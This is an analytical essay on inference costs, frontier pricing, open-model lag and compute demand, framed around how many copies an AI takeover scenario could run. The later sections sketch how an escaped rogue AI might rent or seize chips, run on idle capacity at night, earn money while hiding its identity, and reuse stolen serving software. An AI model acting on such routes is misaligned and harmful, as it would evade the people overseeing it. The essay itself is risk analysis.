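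The acceleration may be a catch-up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model finished around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If OpenAI solved the old problems and then used the hardware that had built up, its loss would drop suddenly without a lasting change of pace. Anthropic's record fits this reading. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

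Other doubts concern the measurement. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code, and a model trained on more code would do better on it without improving as much elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but doubts it and takes the data as further evidence that progress is accelerating.

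OpenAI's chart does not show how much compute each model took to train, which Raschka also regrets. This is the chart's biggest gap for judging the cost of a copy. The loss curve alone does not show whether a lower loss came from a better method, which makes copies of a given ability cheaper, or from a larger model, which makes each copy more expensive.

Anthropic has released some of this missing information about its own models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He credited rapid algorithmic progress. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says the figure covers the later stages of training as well as pretraining, though a commenter there notes that "most" leaves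 room for the largest models to have used more. Even so, if capability is rising without ever larger training runs, it is less likely that ever larger models explain the gains, and more likely that copies will be cheap to run.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss misses the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and its successes are reinforced. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which led o3 to write far more tokens before answering. Training that makes a model more capable may therefore also raise the cost of each task.

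Broader measures of capability also do not show the break that appears in the loss. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so scores can rise while loss hardly changes, and vice versa. If they are right, pretraining could improve quickly without the cost of a task falling equally fast. The 2026 data make faster efficiency gains more likely, but they are weak evidence that the threefold rate for inference has already risen.

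### What could slow the decline?

Some past gains cannot be repeated. Kimi K2.6's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, or 4 bits each. The norm was once 16 bits, so the memory needed for parameters has fallen fourfold. No parameter can take less than one bit, so lower precision can save at most another factor of four, and the loss of accuracy would probably offset some of that. Gains from keeping chips busier are also limited, because utilization cannot exceed 100%. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that this kind of engineering might yield a 20-fold gain over a crude first version, and perhaps threefold more after many months of work.

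Small models have limited room for knowledge. A billion parameters at 4 bits each take up half a gigabyte, and no training method can store more information in them than that. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, open-weight models that use all their parameters for every token stopped improving at an error rate of about 40% on GPQA Diamond, while mixtures of experts reached lower error rates. This may reflect the limit on storage, although the mixtures of experts were often newer and had other advantages. A small model can look up facts instead of storing them, but then it has more input to process. Looking things up helps less with skills that a model must have learned.

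Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, is another constraint, because generating each output token requires reading the parameters again. Gundlach and colleagues found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices. Recent chips have eased the problem, which is why the world's capacity to run agents has grown faster than its raw computing power. Models that generate several tokens at once would ease it further.

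Distillation has a different weakness, because it needs a better model to learn from. If the largest models stopped improving, the small models trained to imitate them would catch up and then stop improving too. A halt in frontier training, whether from regulation or lack of money, would therefore slow the fall in running costs after a lag.

Still, efficiency gains have continued for a long time as one method replaced another. Nanochat, a small open project, matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 did. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this reduction could be the product of sixfold cheaper hardware, fivefold better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold better engineering and eightfold better data. AI systems may also find the next methods faster than people would. OpenAI thinks a rapid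 series of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

### The next five years

Hardware will probably keep getting cheaper at about its present pace. If performance per dollar grows 30% a year, it will rise almost fourfold in five years. Markups will not keep falling, because sellers cannot price below cost for long. The evidence from mathematics suggests that falling markups have already contributed a good deal to the fall in cost.

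Improvements to serving software can probably produce one more large saving. The maximum fourfold saving from lower precision and a threefold saving from other engineering would together make copies 12 times cheaper, equivalent to getting 1.6 times cheaper each year for five years. Shorter reasoning could save a lot on tasks where models write far more than they need to, but each task requires some minimum amount of reasoning, and nobody knows how close the best models are to it.

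Smaller models are the most durable source of savings, provided that frontier models keep improving. They probably account for most of the threefold annual gain so far. Their limited storage restricts factual knowledge more than the planning and coding that a takeover would require.

A reasonable estimate is that compute per copy will keep falling threefold a year for the next two or three years, with a range of twofold to sixfold. Over five years, a threefold annual rate gives a 243-fold reduction. If the rate dropped to twofold after the first two years, the reduction would be 72-fold, and chips that now run a thousand copies could run 72,000. A sustained sixfold rate would give a reduction of nearly 8,000-fold, but by the square-root rule it would require training efficiency to improve 36-fold a year, unless distillation and shorter reasoning made up the difference. For a newly reached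 capability, compute per copy might fall faster than these rates at first.

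## Do the most capable models get cheaper to run too?

Developers can use an efficiency gain to offer the same performance for less, or they can spend as much as before and build a better model. They have done both, so the cost of a given level of performance has fallen quickly, while the cost of running the best available model has often risen.

Gundlach and colleagues use invented numbers to explain how inference can get cheaper while the best models get more expensive to run. If the price of inference falls to a tenth, but a 1% improvement in performance takes 100 times as much inference, the new best model costs ten times as much to run as the old one.

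The first AI capable of a takeover will probably be a frontier model when it appears, so the number of copies that can run at that point depends on how much frontier models cost to run.

### The cost of the best model

Gundlach and colleagues estimated that, on three benchmarks, the cost of running whichever model held the record at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold. The questions did not change, so the record-holders must have used more tokens on each question, or more expensive ones. However, the estimates rest on only seven data points for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other two benchmarks. A model also counts as a record-holder no matter how much its last point or two added to the cost.

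To see how much of the progress depended on spending, they fitted two equations to the scores of the best-value models:

**logit(score) = a + b × t**

**logit(score) = a + c × t + d × log(price)**

The logit of a score p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where gains are harder to make. In these equations, t is the time in years, b is the total rate of progress, and c is the rate when the cost of running the test stays the same. On GPQA Diamond, b was 1.30 and c was 0.68, so about half of the progress was associated with higher prices. Starting from a score of 50%, a year of progress would raise the score to 79% at the total rate and to 66% at the constant-cost rate.

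Spending mattered much less on the other two benchmarks. Record-setting models improved 12% faster than the cost-adjusted rate on SWE-bench Verified and 14% faster on competition mathematics, compared with 48% faster on GPQA Diamond. In mathematics, models that cost 10 cents to test matched the scores that models costing a dollar to test had reached three months earlier.

These are correlations, and an expensive model usually has other advantages, such as newer training data. When Gundlach and colleagues looked only at the record-holders on GPQA Diamond, adding price to the equation did not change the estimated rate of progress. But that sample had only seven data points, which is too few to separate the effects of time and price when both rise together.

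The developers' own price lists for 2026 show a smaller and less regular increase. The last column below assumes three input tokens for every output token.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Mixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | $1.75 | $14 | $4.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $20 | $8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $20 |
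| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 | $12 | $4.50 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $20 | $8 |

GPT-4 cost $37.50 on the same mix in March 2023, almost twice as much as Astra. The price of a frontier token has therefore not grown exponentially, so any large increase in the cost of frontier work since then must come from using more tokens.

Whether prices rose or fell within 2026 depends on the company. Google Cloud charges $4 and $20 for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with $2 and $12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although a promotion halved Argon's price until the end of November. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price about four times that of GPT-5.3. But OpenAI also lists Astra as "GPT-6 Pro", and it had sold Pro versions of earlier models, so the comparison with GPT-5.3 is imperfect. The standard version, GPT-6 Sol, costs slightly less than GPT-5.3.

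Anthropic cut its top price by 20%, but the cost of a task may not have fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the new model scored 49.1% on a difficult coding benchmark, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1. Both scores come from high effort settings, so the newer model may have used more tokens to achieve its higher score.

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters that buyers should judge price per completed task instead of per token, according to CloudZero, a software vendor. This argument suited OpenAI, which was introducing an expensive model. Per completed task, Astra cost 64% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, and it scored six points higher on Artificial Analysis's index.

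### Does progress depend on ever more inference?

Toby Ord thinks frontier models are becoming more expensive because of how developers now improve them. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he examines reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which models learn by practice. RL taught the first reasoning models to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long as before, and added only about 1% to the cost of training. But most of the improvement came from the longer reasoning, which users had to pay for every time they ran the model.

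Ord then compares the gains from more inference with the gains from more RL compute, using two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, a school mathematics competition, using 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore raised the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference. Ord estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Later models fit this pattern. For example, o3 uses about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same scores on two benchmarks, which is what Ord would expect if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL training.

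Developers could accept such poor returns while RL was a tiny part of the training budget. But xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that RL had come to use as much compute as pretraining. If each uses one unit, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from two units to eleven, or 5.5 times as much. Each further tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by almost ten. Ord concludes that RL can provide few further gains without a large increase in training compute, and that longer reasoning is the main way left to turn more compute into better performance. If so, each new level of capability will cost more to use than the one before.

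In a reply for Epoch AI, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain accepts that RL helps largely by letting models use longer outputs, and that hard tasks often need more steps. But Denain argues that the expense does not last, because newer models reach the same result with cheaper tokens, fewer tokens or both. Denain estimates that the cost of a given result falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year.

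Denain's example comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million to solve the same share. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. This single comparison supports the bottom of Denain's range.

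Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord's slopes depend on a handful of points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study of RL at a much smaller scale, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a standard one. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it cost so little.

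Denain also has reservations about the falling costs, because very small models may never manage general work as agents, and models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. These limits matter a lot for takeover scenarios, in which an AI would have to recover from surprises over weeks or months.

Ord and Denain disagree less than it first appears. Ord is mainly describing the price of a capability when it arrives, and Denain its price a year or two later. In a second essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord expects that people will have to wait for expensive new capabilities to get cheaper, which implies that they do. Ord's forecast assumed that gains from pretraining had stalled, but data that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 contradict that, so developers can improve their models through pretraining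 as well as longer reasoning.

We can combine both trends to estimate how long a new capability would take to fall to today's frontier cost. Suppose the best AI today costs $1 for some unit of work, the cost of the best model triples each year, and the cost of a fixed capability falls tenfold each year. A capability that arrives in two years will cost $9 at first and take about another 11 months to fall to $1. If frontier costs instead rise 18-fold a year, it will cost $324 at first and take another two and a half years. The faster rate seems unlikely to last, since it would raise the cost of an Astra-level task at the frontier from $3.26 to about $19,000 in three years. Few customers would pay that unless the work was correspondingly more valuable.

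### Longer tasks or more expensive work?

The cost per task may have risen partly because the tasks have become longer. An agent that does a week's work will cost more than one that does an hour's, but it may still be cheaper for each hour of human work it replaces. The number of human-equivalent workers that a stock of chips can run depends on this hourly cost. Ord points out that if models learn to do tasks three times as long at three times the cost, their cost relative to human labour stays the same.

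Ord estimated hourly costs using METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. Ord took a chart of how each model's time horizon grew with spending and divided the spending by the horizon to get a cost per hour of human work. At their most economical settings, the models cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near the limits of the models' ability, the cost rose to $13 an hour for Grok 4, $120 for GPT-5 and $350 for o3. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs.

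Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but it is probably weaker than that. Much of the apparent increase comes from OpenAI's reasoning models, whose prices METR had estimated from the cost of the older o1. Ord also did not plot hourly cost against release date. Finally, a model's time horizon depends partly on its successes on tasks longer than that horizon. Dividing a budget large enough for those tasks by the shorter horizon overstates what a typical hour of work costs.

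The benchmark data avoid this problem because every model answered the same questions, but short exam questions are a poor substitute for long projects. The best model's cost per question has risen. The protection from scarce computing power depends instead on how much compute a frontier model needs to do the work of one human worker, and it is still uncertain whether that has risen too.

### How soon others catch up

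The lag between open-weight and closed models is a rough measure of how long a frontier capability stays exclusive. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of three months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released five months earlier.

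The lag has not grown much since. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open models took to match frontier models' earlier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is also much cheaper than the models it competes with. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports a price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of Astra's. Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its index, ahead of Astra and Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. It was available in October, seven weeks after Astra's release.

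A single index can understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports longer-than-average lags for cybersecurity and for visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture, where the lag is about seven months. Epoch counts these lags from a closed model's public release. Developers often have stronger unreleased models, so the delay between a capability first appearing inside a company and reaching an open model is longer.

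The largest open models can be downloaded freely, but running many copies of them still takes racks of expensive chips, so the lag for models that run on consumer hardware is more revealing. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. It concludes that new frontier capabilities will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year.

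That estimate dates from August 2025, but scores in Epoch AI's 2026 data suggest something similar still held in early 2026. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba released in February, has 35 billion parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, they take up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card. The model scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147.3, and the margins of error overlap.

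Even so, the most capable models keep improving while others catch up. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A cheap model in December 2026 may match an expensive one from September, but by then a more capable model will have succeeded the expensive one.

### Absolute and relative danger

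How much these lags matter depends on whether an AI becomes dangerous by reaching a certain level of capability or by being ahead of other AI. In the first case, an AI that can plan over months, deceive its overseers and acquire money and hardware might threaten human control whatever other AI exists. In the second, an AI that could have overpowered the world of 2026 might have little chance in 2029 if its opponents use much better AI.

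The case for an absolute level is that many human defences change slowly. People do not become harder to bribe, blackmail or persuade each time a developer releases a model, and factories, power grids and armies take years to rebuild. If an AI of a certain ability can exploit these weaknesses, it will still be able to exploit them when its running costs have fallen tenfold or a hundredfold. By then many more people will be able to run it, so there will be more chances for someone to lose control of it. On this view, the relevant price is that of a fixed level of capability, and the protection steadily disappears as that price falls.

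One argument is that a model's danger depends on how capable it is compared with the AI used to defend against it. Companies and governments can use AI to find intrusions, watch other AI systems and plan a response. If their AI is a generation ahead, even many copies of an older model may fail, because the defenders can anticipate what it will try. Only a system at or near the frontier could then succeed, and such a system is expensive to run. Scarce computing power would therefore keep providing some protection with each new generation, even as older models became cheaper.

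Frontier systems could become scarcer. If the price of a frontier task triples each year while a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, the compute needed per task grows about fourfold a year, assuming markups stay the same. The world's stock of compute has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year. At those rates, the world's chips could complete about a third fewer frontier tasks each year. This is the best numerical argument that scarce compute will keep protecting against AI takeover, but it depends on the rise in frontier prices, which is uncertain.

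However, as one reader replied to Kidd, high costs restrain a terrorist group or an escaped AI but not a leading lab. They would also do little to stop a rogue AI that gained control of its developer's chips. So if danger is relative, scarcity protects least against the AI systems most likely to be dangerous.

The relative view also depends on defenders using the better AI. A model four months behind the frontier may still be far ahead of the AI that a hospital, a ministry or a power company has installed. Such a model should be compared with the AI its opponents are using, which could be years older than the best one on sale.

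The truth probably lies between the two views. A dangerous AI needs some minimum ability, and it may become less dangerous as its opponents improve. The risk then depends on whether it becomes affordable before they catch up. If a model costs 1,000 times too much to run, as Kidd estimated for systems like o3, and costs fall tenfold each year, it becomes affordable in three years. If defenders' AI improves enough to make the model harmless after one year, the model is still 100 times too expensive then. But if defenders need four years, it will already have been affordable for a year.

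## Does growing demand use up the savings?

Growing demand might keep chips scarce even as inference gets cheaper. If each gain in efficiency attracts enough new work to fill the hardware it frees, a rogue AI will find few idle chips, however little compute each copy needs.

### Coal and the arithmetic of demand

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons disputed the belief that more efficient engines would save coal. "The very contrary is the truth", he wrote (quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing*, 2024). Steam engines needed less coal than before for the same work, yet Britain was burning more of it. In *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, a paper on cryptocurrency mining, Hull and Sattath (2026) explain that efficiency has two opposing effects. Better engines burn less coal for each unit of output, but they also make the output cheaper, so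 people buy more of it. Coal use rises only if the extra output takes more coal than the better engines save.

The size of the second effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. Suppose AI becomes g times as efficient, sellers pass on the whole saving, and the elasticity is a constant E. The price falls to 1/g of its old level, and the results are:

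**growth in use of AI = g^E**

**growth in compute used = g^E ÷ g = g^(E − 1)**

Compute use therefore rises only if E is greater than 1. For a tenfold gain in efficiency, the formulas give:

| Elasticity | Use of AI | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

People use more AI in all three cases. Even with an elasticity of 0.5, which leaves two-thirds of the chips idle, they use about three times as much as before.

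With an elasticity of 1.5, meeting demand takes 3.2 times as many chips. If nobody can supply them, the existing chips can do only ten times as much work, and customers bid up the price of chip time until demand matches supply. Chip time becomes about 2.2 times as expensive, but each unit of AI work, and so each copy of an AI, still costs 4.6 times less to run than before.

### How strongly demand responds to price

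Zhang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* that companies redesign their products when tokens get cheaper, which is a reason to expect demand to respond strongly to lower prices. At high prices, a company sends the model one question and takes its first answer. Once the price falls far enough, it becomes worthwhile to let an agent reason at length, keep more text in memory and use other software, and a single request can set off hundreds of steps.

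Zhang and Zhang simulated a market in which the price of tokens suddenly halved. The simulated companies increased the depth of their agents' reasoning by 45%, their memory by 38% and their use of software tools by 25%. Total token use rose with an elasticity of 1.42. The simulated companies follow the rules of the theory, so these results only indicate how large the effect would be if real companies behaved the same way.

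The best measurements come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same open-weight model there at different prices, so Demirer and colleagues could measure how each host's sales of a given model changed with its price. They estimated elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11. The second has a standard error of 0.22, so the true value could easily be above or below 1.

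The elasticity for the whole market should be smaller. When a customer moves from an expensive host to a cheap one, the cheap host's sales rise but total use does not. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run, but they do not rule one out over several years, because companies take time to decide where to use AI.

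OpenAI discounted two of its GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, which was not discounted. Most of the market share OpenAI gained came from other developers. The increases therefore mainly measure how readily customers switch models, and would greatly overstate how much total demand responds to lower prices.

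In a later version of their paper, Zhang and Zhang used market data to estimate how a model's share of use depends on its price. Their main result implies an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model. This estimate is probably too low, because expensive models may have advantages that aren't in the data. Other methods gave values up to about 2.

Older studies of cloud computing give a similar range. Hull and Sattath cite an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's rented computers in 2013. One later study found 0.63 to 0.94 for most types of machine, and another found about 0.5. None of these studies looked at AI in particular.

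An elasticity slightly below 1 is a reasonable guess for the whole AI market over a few months. Over several years it could well be higher, because companies would have time to make the changes that Zhang and Zhang describe.

### Lower prices or better models?

Total token use has grown about tenfold a year. A better model can attract new work even if its price per token stays the same, so this growth may not all be Jevons's paradox, as people often call it. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token on OpenRouter hardly changed during 2025, because customers kept moving to better models. In Zhang and Zhang's later data, which cover a longer period, the average price fell by 17% a year. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.1, a 17% fall would increase use by only about 23%.

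Prices at constant quality fell much faster, by a factor of 3.4 a year in Zhang and Zhang's index. At the same elasticity, that drop would produce nearly fourfold growth. If the cost of a completed task fell tenfold, an elasticity of 1 could explain all the growth. The totals alone therefore cannot show how much of the growth came from people responding to lower prices and how much came from better models, new customers and longer tasks.

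Data on company spending are ambiguous in the same way. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the consultancy Bain's estimate that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token use grew by 450%. That implies total spending rose to about 2.75 times its earlier level. If the lower price had caused all of the growth in use, the elasticity would be about 2.5, well above most of the measured values. Bain's analysts point instead to companies upgrading to newer models and giving agents more complex work.

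New model releases rarely cause a sudden jump in total use. On OpenRouter, Demirer and colleagues saw little change from the existing trend after most major launches. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, mostly took over work from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Google's cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to expand the market. Growth probably comes mostly from companies gradually finding more uses for AI, which a comparison of the weeks before and after a launch would miss.

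Researchers disagree about how long this growth can continue. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for reasoning models has no natural limit as long as more compute gives better answers, so even a 1,000-fold gain in software efficiency would probably go into deeper reasoning and wider use. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) argues that a company may not buy much more AI evaluation of work if it has little work waiting, if the extra checks are of little value, or if integrating and reviewing the results costs more than running the model.

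The second argument is more convincing for any single task, because further reasoning adds little once a model answers a question reliably. But total demand can keep growing as models become able to do new tasks, which would compete for the same chips.

### How many tokens can the world's chips produce?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* compares this growth with supply. In the study, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla imagined running the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. These 3.4 million chips, in racks of 72, made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Each user had to receive at least 35 tokens a second.

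The model assumes that a rack's speed depends on the slower of two jobs, doing the arithmetic and moving data to and from memory. Consider requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output on a GB200 rack. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user. Reading the parameters 1,000 times takes 869 milliseconds, however many users share the rack, and reading each user's cache adds another half a millisecond. With B users, the time in milliseconds to complete all their requests is:

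**time = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B**

The two are equal at about 870 users. The rack then produces 870,000 tokens in 1.3 seconds, or roughly 670,000 a second. A more detailed calculation gives 640,000.

Real racks are slower because chips must communicate with one another and software wastes some of their time. Emberson and Sevilla therefore fitted their model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic design as K2.6. The runs came from InferenceX, a collection of tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their theoretical arithmetic speed and 30% of their theoretical memory speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowered the rack's estimated output to 400,000 tokens a second.

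The correction is uncertain for a full rack. The original model overestimated the speed of the test runs fivefold on average, but by less for the faster ones, and even the largest Kimi runs used much less hardware than a full rack. The result for all the chips also depends heavily on the length of the requests:

| Input and output per request | Output of all 3.4 million chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 tokens (general use) | 20 billion tokens a second |
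| 25,000 and 1,000 tokens (typical coding agent) | 6 billion tokens a second |
| 128,000 and 1,000 tokens (long agent session) | 500 million tokens a second |

Emberson and Sevilla estimate that this capacity grows 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. Arithmetic speed also grows 3.4-fold a year, and they expect it to limit long-run growth in capacity because memory speed grows faster, at 4.1-fold a year.

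### Is demand already close to that limit?

Emberson and Sevilla started their estimate of demand with current traffic. Google had said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products. The newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both figures had grown about tenfold in a year.

These figures probably include input tokens, which take much less computing power to process. If there were eight input tokens for every output token, Google would have been generating about 130 million output tokens a second, and all providers together roughly 560 million. The combined figure is less than 3% of the 20 billion a second that the chips could produce with requests of this length. If demand kept growing tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand would catch up in a little over three years.

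A shortage could come much sooner if more people used AI as heavily as some software engineers do. Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers up to $300 of tokens a day, which would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens each per day if the input was 25 times as long as the output. Emberson and Sevilla assumed that 47% of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers used AI every day, and estimated that at these rates those engineers would use 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could produce 6 billion a second with typical coding requests, but only 500 million with the longest ones.

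The top of that range is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that every engineer who uses AI daily spends as much as Apple's largest allowance permits. But it leaves out every other profession, and engineers' use is still growing.

Emberson and Sevilla list several other weaknesses. They do not know which models produce today's tokens, how large the closed models are or how much longer requests have become. Providers' prices also changed over the period. Their comparison leaves out improvements in efficiency, which increase demand for models of a given size by making them more capable, but reduce it by letting smaller models do the same work. As Stewart notes, Epoch AI publishes such pieces as the informal views of individual authors.

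The comparison also treats all of the chips as available for inference, although developers need many for training and research. But it leaves out the 60% of computing power that comes from other chips. The finding that demand is growing faster than supply is more reliable than the estimate of when demand will match supply.

### The market in 2026

There were signs of a shortage of computing power by the spring of 2026. Anthropic reduced usage quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to use its models at other times. *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, a survey from May 2026, describes a "supply-demand crisis" and attributes it to agents, which use far more tokens than ordinary requests. In July, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had adjusted their prices and rate limits.

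Rogelberg reports that the price of a token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. Uber used up its AI budget for the year in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Caps like this limit how much of the growth in demand companies will pay for, at least until they find more valuable uses.

Suppliers responded by building more capacity. The largest cloud companies spent $156 billion on capital investment in the first quarter of 2026, up from $141 billion in the previous quarter. Stewart reports that Epoch AI projects $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027.

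Emberson and Sevilla expected that in a shortage, tokens from large models would become more expensive and everyday users would move to smaller models. By late 2026, prices had not consistently followed this pattern, since Google's top model had become more expensive but Anthropic's had become cheaper.

List prices may be a poor guide to shortages, since they changed in only 3.5% of weekly observations in Zhang and Zhang's market data. Instead of raising prices, a company short of chips can ration access with quotas, as Anthropic did. But OpenAI would have had little reason to cut Luna's price by 80% if it had lacked the capacity to serve a small model. Most likely, capacity was tight for the most capable models at busy times, but there was no general shortage of compute for AI.

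### What a full data centre means for a rogue AI

A rogue AI that has escaped its developer must rent chips or use them without permission. High demand makes both harder. To rent chips, it would have to pay as much as legitimate customers and might have to wait for capacity. If it broke into a busy data centre, its copies would slow down other people's work, giving the operator a strong financial reason to investigate. In a half-empty data centre, its copies could run on chips that nobody was watching closely.

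Expensive chips are a real obstacle to a rogue AI, but they do not exclude a capable one from the market. Companies pay high prices for chips because the work done on them is valuable, and a rogue AI might earn money by doing similar work. It would have to hide its identity from customers and payment companies, and its copies would have less time for other plans while they were earning money.

Even a fleet that is short of capacity at midday can have idle chips at night. Anthropic's efforts to move its customers to quieter hours suggest that demand for its models varies in this way. A rogue AI that did not need to answer anyone immediately could do most of its work when chips were idle.

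The protection also weakens as hardware and software improve. Suppose rising demand reduces the idle share of the world's chips from 20% to 5%, which cuts the number of copies that could run on idle chips to a quarter. If the stock of compute grows 2.6-fold a year and the compute needed per copy falls to a third, the same share of the stock can run 7.8 times as many copies a year later. At that rate, the number of copies that could run on idle chips would return to its earlier level in about eight months.

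Growing demand would keep the number constant only if the idle share fell nearly eightfold every year, from 5% to about 0.6% and then to 0.08%. Operators could not run data centres that close to full capacity, because they need some reserve for busy periods and broken equipment.

A shortage also gives developers more reason to improve efficiency. OpenAI reports that work on the low-level code for its chips helped cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20%, and that further experiments increased the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. The company expects its models to find such savings faster as they improve. A rogue AI that stole the serving software along with the model would get the same savings.

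### High demand puts more copies to work

Demand has a second effect, which weakens the argument from scarcity. When customers will pay for more AI, companies build more chips and keep more of them in use. Legitimate users then run far more copies of AI systems, and these copies could be dangerous if they acted together against human interests.

An example with invented growth rates and idle shares shows both effects. At the end of 2025, 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, and the example assumes for simplicity that each copy of the AI needs one. A year later, each copy needs a third of one. If demand is high, the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold and 95% are busy, while if demand is low, the stock grows by half and 70% are busy.

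| | Copies at work now | Copies at work in a year | Room on idle chips now | Room on idle chips in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High demand | 15.2 million | 119 million | 0.8 million | 6.2 million |
| Low demand | 11.2 million | 50 million | 4.8 million | 21.6 million |

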